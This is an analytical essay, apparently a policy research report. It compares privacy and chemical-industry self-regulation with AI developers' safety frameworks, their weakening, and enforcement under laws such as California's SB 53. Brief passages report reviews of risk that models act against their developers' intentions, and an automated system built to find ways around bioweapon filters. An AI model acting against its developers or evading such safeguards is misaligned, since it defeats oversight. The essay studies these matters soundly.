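Another design feature is a duty or penalty that still applies after a company leaves the scheme. Companies that left Safe Harbor still had to protect the data they had received. That duty didn't stop more than 1,000 companies from leaving by 2013. The early codes had nothing similar, and the World Privacy Forum notes that their members could usually drop out at any time.

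### Does a threat keep a code alive?

A company that fears a law has a reason to support a code that might prevent it. The NAI is the best test of this because the same organisation faced different amounts of pressure. As the FTC lost interest, the NAI lost most of its members and its upkeep lapsed. The World Privacy Forum's *The Network Advertising Initiative* shows that TRUSTe reported 30 complaints about the NAI's opt-out cookies in March 2002, but by 2005 was publishing only a total of the issues it had resolved.

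Membership in the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) recovered when the FTC returned to online privacy. Online advertising had also grown a lot by then, so there were more companies to recruit, but the timing fits well with the theory that regulatory pressure sustains self-regulation.

The years after 2013 fit this pattern less well. The federal threat weakened again when the Do Not Track bill stalled that year, and California didn't pass its privacy law until 2018. But the NAI didn't collapse in those five years, and it updated its code for mobile apps. By then it had staff and a routine of annual reviews. A threat therefore seems to matter more for getting companies into a new or failing scheme than for keeping an established one going.

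A threatened law can also pass, which isn't necessarily good for the code. Both the data brokers' group and the NAI cited new laws as a reason to retreat.

### Who checks, and who pays the checker?

Outsiders can catch only breaches that are visible from outside the company. Google and Twitter both came under FTC orders in 2011. Google's workaround for Safari's cookie blocking was visible in the browser, and a graduate student exposed it within months. Twitter used phone numbers collected for security for advertising too, but it did so inside its own systems, and outsiders missed it for six years.

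The advertising industry has at least said that it accepts outside checks. In *Measuring a glass as it fills up*, Curran wrote as the NAI's executive director that consumers, policymakers and privacy advocates could see advertising practices, and that it was appropriate for others to evaluate the industry's programmes. The claim about visibility is half true, since outsiders could see a network's cookies but not how it chose an ad.

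Making violations visible isn't enough by itself. Researchers could easily find faulty P3P policies, but neither Internet Explorer nor the FTC did much about them, so websites that posted nonsensical ones had no reason to stop.

None of the voluntary schemes had an assessor fully independent of the companies it judged. BBBOnline was the strictest certifier, but according to the World Privacy Forum, it withdrew a decision in 2000 under pressure from the company concerned and issued a more favourable one. The most encouraging evidence for independent assessment comes from Facebook. Its assessor under the first FTC order found its privacy controls effective, while an assessor under the stricter second order reported serious gaps. But the second order changed much more than the choice of assessor, so it is hard to know why the findings differed.

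### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each member assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

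Researchers disagreed about whether such a scheme could work. Optimists expected regular meetings, embarrassment in front of other chief executives and shared know-how to improve the worst companies. Pessimists expected free riding. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when an industry fails to police itself, the whole industry suffers much of the harm. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, and a heavy polluter might even join to shield itself from scrutiny.

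King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested these theories on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, with data from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, so they didn't have to rely on the association's own figures. Their method had four steps:

1. Weight each chemical by how toxic it is and add up each plant's emissions.
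2. Estimate what a plant of the same size, in the same part of the industry, would normally emit that year.
3. Measure how far each plant was above or below that level, and average the results for each company.
4. Compare how quickly members and non-members improved.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. From 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members.

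The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and Responsible Care might have encouraged this by drawing attention to nonmembers. But there was no sign that members improved faster than nonmembers.

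King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who can find out what its companies do. In 2005 the association partly adopted this idea by requiring members to be certified by outside bodies. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, before and after the change. The later version of their study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and adjusted for companies choosing whether to join. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions.

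This shows that adding a certifier to a voluntary scheme isn't a reliable fix, but it doesn't prove that independent checks are useless. A certifier can only check a company against the existing standard, and a standard made up of management practices might not reduce pollution much. Responsible Care was by then more than 20 years old, so like Safe Harbor, it had lasted a long time without good evidence that its members behaved better.

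### Precise promises and outside seats

A precise promise prevents companies from complying through trivial changes. One of Responsible Care's codes required only "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices.

The DAA made one precise promise and one vague one at about the same time. The rules on its advertising icon specified what companies had to display and set a deadline, which prompted a burst of changes in the final weeks. The DAA's pledge to honour a browser signal did not define what honouring it meant, and no one carried it out. An icon also cost advertising companies much less than ending tracking would have, so precision doesn't fully explain the difference.

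Precise terms don't guarantee compliance either. Safe Harbor's requirement to renew certification every year was very precise, yet in 2008 more than 400 of the companies on the list had let their certifications expire. Precision helps mainly by making a breach easy to prove, which is why the FTC's cases mostly concerned false claims of membership. But a company that finds a precise promise inconvenient has to break or rewrite it, when it could have just reinterpreted a vague one. Precision may therefore lead some companies that would have quietly failed to comply to openly weaken their promises instead.

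Outsiders on the governing body might resist that kind of rewriting. Britain's National Consumer Council took this idea furthest in its 2000 checklist for credible self-regulation, which said independent representatives should fill up to 75% of the seats, or more. The checklist's 15 items, which the World Privacy Forum reproduces, also include measurable standards, published performance indicators and commercially significant sanctions.

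No privacy scheme had a board with outside members and real authority over companies. The early programmes typically had few or no consumer representatives. The working groups for P3P and Do Not Track included people from outside industry, but both closed after companies lost interest. Neither group had any power over websites, so we can learn little from their failure about what a board with real authority could do. Responsible Care had a Public Advisory Panel, which could only advise. A former member, writing in *Environmental Ethics*, took the panel's abolition as a sign of the chemical industry's "tepid commitment" to the programme.

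The council's checklist also describes a scheme that the public could trust, but surprisingly it doesn't cover why a company would join or what would stop it from leaving. BBBOnline came closer to the council's ideal than most schemes of its time, with outside verification, a complaints process and published statistics, yet it seems to have closed because too few websites wanted to take part.

### What larger samples of websites add

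Statistical studies can compare far more companies than case histories can, but they have had trouble finding members of self-regulatory programs to study. Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, started with the 10,000 most visited websites that had existed since at least 2007. DAA membership had no effect on the sites' privacy and security performance. TRUSTe's certified sites did worse than similar uncertified sites on some measures of privacy but not others.

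Only about 100 of the sites, roughly 1%, belonged to the DAA, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The sample also left out many of the DAA's advertising networks, which matter a great deal to privacy but attract few visitors of their own. Listokin, whose research received a grant from Google, concluded that settling the question requires a better measure of privacy.

None of the 17 adult websites in Marotta-Wurgler's sample claimed to follow an outside standard, but their policies met 53% of the FTC's 2012 privacy guidelines, compared with 38% for the whole sample. For the guidelines on sharing data with other companies, the figures were 68% and 36%. The likely explanation is that visitors to these sites care a lot about discretion and would go elsewhere if they didn't get it. If customers care enough, the risk of losing them may be a better incentive than a privacy seal.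 But the group is small, and the sites' practices may not match their policies.

### How much can 11 rows show?

The feature table has 11 rows. A statistical model that estimated a baseline and the effects of eight features would have nine parameters, nearly as many as there are rows, so it would fit almost any pattern. The rows also aren't independent, because the cases share companies and regulators. Eight features and three outcomes make 24 possible relationships, so at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance even if none were real.

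The table can therefore help rank hypotheses, but it can't isolate causes. The ratings below are judgments that give most weight to comparisons where other factors are the same.

| Feature | Evidence that it helps the scheme survive | Evidence that it protects the substance | Evidence that it improves compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal backstop | Moderate | Moderate | Good, if someone enforces it |
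| Benefit lost on leaving | Good | Weak | None |
| Threat of a law | Moderate, mainly for new schemes | Weak | Weak |
| Specific, dated promises | None | None | Weak |
| Checks by outsiders | None | None | Weak |
| Independent assessor | None | None | Mixed |
| Cost to quitting | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Non-industry seats | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended and can easily see the pattern they expect, so a prediction made in advance is better evidence. In 1999 the law professor Angela Campbell studied self-regulation in broadcasting, films, comic books and other media and identified five factors that affect whether it works: the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards, public participation and the structure of the industry. Campbell recalls in *Industry Self-Regulation of Online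 Privacy* that these factors led her to conclude that online privacy codes were unlikely to succeed. She was right about most of the first wave, though one correct forecast can't show which of the five factors mattered.

The privacy cases can't settle whether a legal backstop works because regulators can punish companies or because companies can't leave without losing something, and this is the most important question they leave open. The four cases with a full legal backstop are also the only four in which companies lose something by leaving. Separating the two explanations would take a scheme that has no regulator behind it and whose members forfeit a large deposit if they leave, and none of the privacy programmes worked that way.

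## How have AI companies kept their safety frameworks so far?

AI companies have kept many of the routine promises in their safety frameworks, such as publishing reports and adding safeguards as models became more dangerous. But by July 2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped the pledge that could be most expensive to keep, which was to stop if a model crossed a danger threshold before they could make it safe.

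### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It classed its models as ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but probably couldn't cause a catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, so Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. If the company could build more capable models before it had the matching safeguards, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

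Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Williams and Freund report that the 2023 version of the policy had an escape clause, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition didn't count. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

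Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and its change log records most of the differences below.

| Version | Date | What got weaker | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; full tests every six months instead of three | A threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
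| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment | Risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | – | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | – | Power for Anthropic's oversight trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A higher capability bar for novel weapons | Less destructive weapons now count |
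| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer staff guaranteed to see unredacted reports; a narrower research threshold | A duty to disclose that redactions exist |

Two of the 2025 changes came shortly before the original promises would have applied. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May. It also narrowed the range of attackers that its security had to stop from stealing the model, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards.

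Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and it added one higher threshold in the same March update. It also thought that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around its filters. The explanations are plausible, but anyone who relied on the 2023 text got less than it promised.

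The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
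- Governments had moved slowly, and federal politics had turned towards competitiveness.
- It might be impossible for one company to build the safeguards for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said, fairly, that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. It also emphasised that it was restructuring the policy before reaching those levels.

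Anthropic may have been quite close to one of its framework's thresholds when it rewrote the framework. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The rewrite removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic did publish a report on that risk the same day, even though it had concluded that its newest model didn't cross the threshold.

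### What replaced it

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the benefits justify it. The company also maintains a roadmap of safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it is about to build a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The other is when every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that its models are safe, in which case Anthropic will match them. Several companies are now close together at the frontier and some have poor safety records, so neither situation seems likely soon.

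Anthropic has also kept adjusting its thresholds. In February it set its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons at models that could "significantly help" groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. In May it changed the threshold to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in August that its models might significantly help such groups but did not meet the new threshold.

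It isn't clear that they would have crossed the old threshold. The February text applied only to weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic, but the current text also covers weapons about as destructive as the pandemic. So Anthropic made this part of the threshold easier to reach and another part harder.

The first serious test of the rewritten policy came on 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that day that it had met its threshold for automated research. The threshold requires AI progress to run at twice its normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

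Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because it had narrowed the threshold in July and could have waited for firmer evidence. But the announcement committed Anthropic to much less than a similar one would have under the old policy. It must keep detailed records of its AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. Protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

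The stricter rules on outside review may not yet apply. Anthropic must get an independent review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If the threshold counts as met only because Anthropic expects a model to cross it, the company could argue that no "highly capable" model exists yet.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

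OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical risk. OpenAI promised not to release a model still rated above "medium" after safeguards, and not to continue developing one still rated above "high".

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause better than an unconditional exemption, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. Anthropic had added a similar clause six months earlier.

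Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model might reach a critical capability before the safeguards were ready. It revised the framework twice in 2025 and extended it to cover new threats, such as models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Meta made its promise to stop development in February 2025.

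xAI had less to weaken, because its framework is so loosely worded. It published a draft in February 2025, said it would finish the document within three months, and took six.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In July 2026, its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

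Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. There are good reasons to be cautious about these grades. The institute has long called for stronger action on AI, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral also objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to inspect and adapt. The finding on pause commitments is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new texts, although "weakened or eliminated" could mean anything from adding an exception to removing the commitment completely.

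### Promises kept

The best example of a framework changing what a company did is probably Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic prepared them before it had a model that clearly needed them. It released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't sure that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them. They included filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed these filters because it needed to comply with its policy. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk for biology without definitive evidence that it was.

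Anthropic has also met its newer commitments on reporting. It published risk reports in February and August 2026, just within the six-month limit. It completed two of its roadmap goals by April and a third in October, almost three months early. For the third goal, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic had to show that the system matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses.

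Outsiders have been able to check some of this work. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report and expected Anthropic to change the public version afterwards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, then examined the August report for METR. Anthropic had rated as low the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

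The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It's encouraging that Anthropic didn't redact any of the review, though it could have vetoed it. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check whether Anthropic had left something out.

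A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up at less than double. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

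The most surprising evidence in Anthropic's favour came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because, in Amodei's words, its misuse filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

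This is very close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February 2026. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so these delays should make a forecaster somewhat less pessimistic. However, six weeks is short, and Anthropic alone decides when to resume. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Promises missed

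Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own framework after the first year and admitted four lapses. For example, it completed one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of other tests. It judged that none of the lapses made its models much more dangerous, which seems right. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly because the deadline had led to rushed work. A later audit would find better compliance partly because the rule had become easier to follow.

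In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure. Its biological weapons filters had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem.

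Anthropic used another model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. More than half came from Anthropic's own teams, and nearly all the rest from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps existed, and raised its February rating of biological risk from "very low" to "low".

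This episode shows why it is hard to judge compliance from outside. For almost a year, anyone relying on public evidence would have concluded that Anthropic had kept its promise about the filters. We know about the failure only because Anthropic published it in one of the risk reports it introduced when it dropped the pause commitment. As The Next Web points out, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's record may look worse than others' because it reports more.

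Missing or late documents are the main evidence of other companies' failures. In 2023, companies promised the White House they would publish a safety report for every significant new model.

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.
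- OpenAI released its deep research tool about three weeks before the safety report. It published no separate report for GPT-4.1, which it said wasn't a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the following month.

These delays are less serious than a missing safeguard, but companies control their own release dates and could easily have waited for the documents.

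The companies that signed up in Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Ten of the original sixteen appear in METR's comparison of published frameworks. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline.

### How outside researchers scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers a wider set of promises. It scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight White House commitments. The average score was 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged about 69%, the eight that joined that September averaged about 45%, and Apple, which joined in 2024, scored 13%.

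The first group may have done better because it included the leading AI developers, which had more safety staff and attracted more scrutiny. Some of the later signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had less reason to publish research on catastrophic risks.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and a company that guards its weights well may not want to describe how. The 53% is therefore better understood as a measure of disclosure than of compliance. It can also overstate compliance, as Anthropic's missing filters show.

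Complying with a weak framework achieves little, so the frameworks' contents matter too. In late 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified clearly when the company would pause development. Low scores aren't surprising, because older industries have had decades to develop such standards. But the missing pause conditions suggest that many companies never promised very much.

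### Is it worse to revise a promise or to keep one you won't follow?

Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's rewrite by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, but it would have expected to fall behind less careful companies and lose influence over safety. It could have kept the commitment and later used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to understate the risk its own models added. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, dropping the commitment and explaining why, and think that risk reports and the roadmap partly make up for the loss.

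They also describe a problem with the old policy that privacy codes didn't have. Because crossing a threshold could trigger a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that it had crossed one. Its November announcement fits this argument, since Anthropic declared a major threshold met once a pause no longer followed. The announcement also fits a less flattering explanation, that the declaration now had little consequence for the company.

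Critics reply that a pause commitment is useful only when the company has a strong incentive not to pause. If Anthropic withdraws the promise because rivals won't pause too, then it was never much of a commitment. Anthropic could also have foreseen that rivals might not pause. It knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it wrote then that their behaviour would not excuse its own.

The commitment always had an escape clause, which defenders can cite, but the original clause mentioned only extreme emergencies, so this defence works better for the 2024 version. Williams and Freund acknowledge that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

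The rewrite is clearly drift, whether or not Anthropic was right to make it. The main disagreement is over whether the old promise would have changed what Anthropic did at a dangerous moment. The ASL-3 safeguards suggest that Anthropic's promises can change its behaviour when it can keep them without giving up much, but nobody has seen what it would do if keeping one meant losing the lead for a year.

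I agree with Williams and Freund about what a company should do once it knows it won't keep a promise, and with the critics about how much anyone should have relied on that promise. Forecasters should give little weight to a pledge that a company can rewrite just before it becomes hard to keep.

### Have the frameworks weakened faster than privacy codes?

The privacy record gave a starting estimate of a 20–25% chance that a central promise would weaken or end within two years, and a 55% chance within four. The AI Safety Index criticised four pause commitments, all of which weakened in less than three years.

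| Company | First framework | First major weakening | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025, clause on rivals | 16 months |
| Meta | February 2025 | By July 2026 | At most 17 months |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | By July 2026 | At most 26 months |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | February 2026, pause commitment dropped | 29 months |

Anthropic's time to a major weakening falls to 13 months if its wider escape clause of October 2024 counts as one. Anyone who counts OpenAI's similar clause should probably count Anthropic's too. If both count, the companies weakened at least three of the four promises within a year and a half.

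Based on the dates in the table, the four commitments lasted a combined total of about 7.3 years, and all four were weakened. That is 0.55 weakenings per commitment per year, which implies a 66% chance that a commitment will be substantially weakened within two years. The same calculation gives 21% for the privacy codes.

But these four companies are in the table because reviewers found that they had weakened their promises. A fairer comparison includes all twelve companies with frameworks. By July 2026, the other eight companies' frameworks had been public for a combined 12 years or so. If none of those eight weakened a central promise, there were four weakenings in a combined 19.3 years, and the chance of a company weakening a central promise within two years falls to 34%. At the privacy rate, we would expect about 2.2 weakenings in those 19.3 years, and four or more would happen by chance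 about one time in five.

The 34% is probably too low, because nobody seems to have examined most of the other eight frameworks as closely. Some of those companies also made promises too vague to weaken. But the four weakenings aren't independent evidence, because the companies watch one another. Both Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly tied their safeguards to what rivals do, so when one company weakens its framework, others become more likely to do the same.

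## Who can punish an AI company for breaking its own framework?

California's attorney general can sue a large AI company for breaking its own safety framework and seek up to $1 million per violation. New York will have a similar law from January 2027, and the European Union can fine a company for handling serious risks badly, regardless of what it promised in its framework. But the biggest case so far, California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, seems to rest on older laws against deception and public nuisance.

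### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

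The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors and protecting model weights. The law doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and it doesn't require a pause commitment. The larger companies must also:

- publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments, no later than the day they release it;
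- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could be about to die or suffer serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

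Some of these duties used to be voluntary. A delay like Google's in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would now probably break the law.

SB 53 also protects employees who report violations or serious dangers, but only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who noticed that a safety filter was off might not be covered. This leaves a gap, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53.

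The $1 million cap is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and far less for the leading developers, though a company could pay more for several violations. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so enforcement depends on one office, as it did with the FTC. Outsiders will have trouble helping because the public can't request the incident reports, although the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027.

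### Breaking a promise or changing it

A company's duty to follow its own framework works much like the FTC's ban on deception. Suppose Northmoor AI, the hypothetical company that kept all its promises while weakening them, is large enough for SB 53 to apply.

1. Northmoor publishes a framework in which it promises to hold back any model that fails a biological weapons test until safeguards are ready.
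2. If it releases a model that failed, the attorney general can set the release beside the promise and sue. The state doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.
3. If Northmoor first changes the promise to say that it "will consider" holding the model back, it can think about it briefly, release the model and comply.
4. Northmoor must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making the change. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for a good justification.

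SB 53 is stricter than deception law in two ways. Companies can't avoid it by staying silent, because they have to publish a framework. They can also face a penalty for a first violation, whereas the FTC usually had to wait for a company to break an order before it could seek a penalty.

In another way, SB 53 is weaker, because it does not tie a model to the framework in force when its training began. Northmoor could apply its weaker promise to a model it had already built and tested, whereas a website that loosened its privacy policy could generally apply the new terms only to data it had not yet collected.

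The 30-day rule also leaves a gap. Read literally, it would let Northmoor change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. That would be risky, because Northmoor must publish a report with the model summarising how it followed the framework, and a misleading summary would be a separate violation.

Requiring companies only to announce and justify changes to their frameworks will probably make drift easier to see without slowing it much. Anthropic was already publishing a change log and its reasons before it dropped its pause commitment, and the Network Advertising Initiative openly defended dropping its nationwide opt-out. Publicity could still deter changes that a company would be embarrassed to explain. The best argument for requiring no more than this is that a regulator that had to approve each change might keep bad tests in use.

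### Anthropic's second framework

Williams and Freund mention in a footnote that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. This could matter because SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework applies to the one the law requires. If that is the compliance document, Anthropic could break a promise in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without violating that provision, and could rewrite the policy without having to justify the change to the state.

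Keeping the compliance document separate from the voluntary policy lets a company promise more than the law requires. If every sentence of the voluntary policy could lead to a $1 million penalty, lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. Anthropic still publishes its reasons for changing its voluntary policy, but California may not be able to enforce the promises that outsiders study most closely.

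SB 53 may also apply to the voluntary policy. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the attorney general could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters were missing from its contractor platforms until April 2026, about three months after SB 53 took effect. Whether that broke the law would depend partly on which document promised the filters and partly on whether Anthropic's public statements about them were reasonable at the time.

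### New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

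The amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

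The main difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can write rules as well as administer the act. A specialist office is more likely to notice a broken promise than an attorney general with a whole state's laws to enforce. It might also use its rules to limit how companies revise their frameworks, though it isn't clear how far its authority goes.

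Unlike both state laws, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A company can't remove that duty by editing its framework. A code of practice explains how to meet the duty, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, but both still have to obey the act.

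Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is probably the closest thing to a legally backed pause commitment, but the companies still write the criteria for "acceptable", which gives them a lot of discretion.

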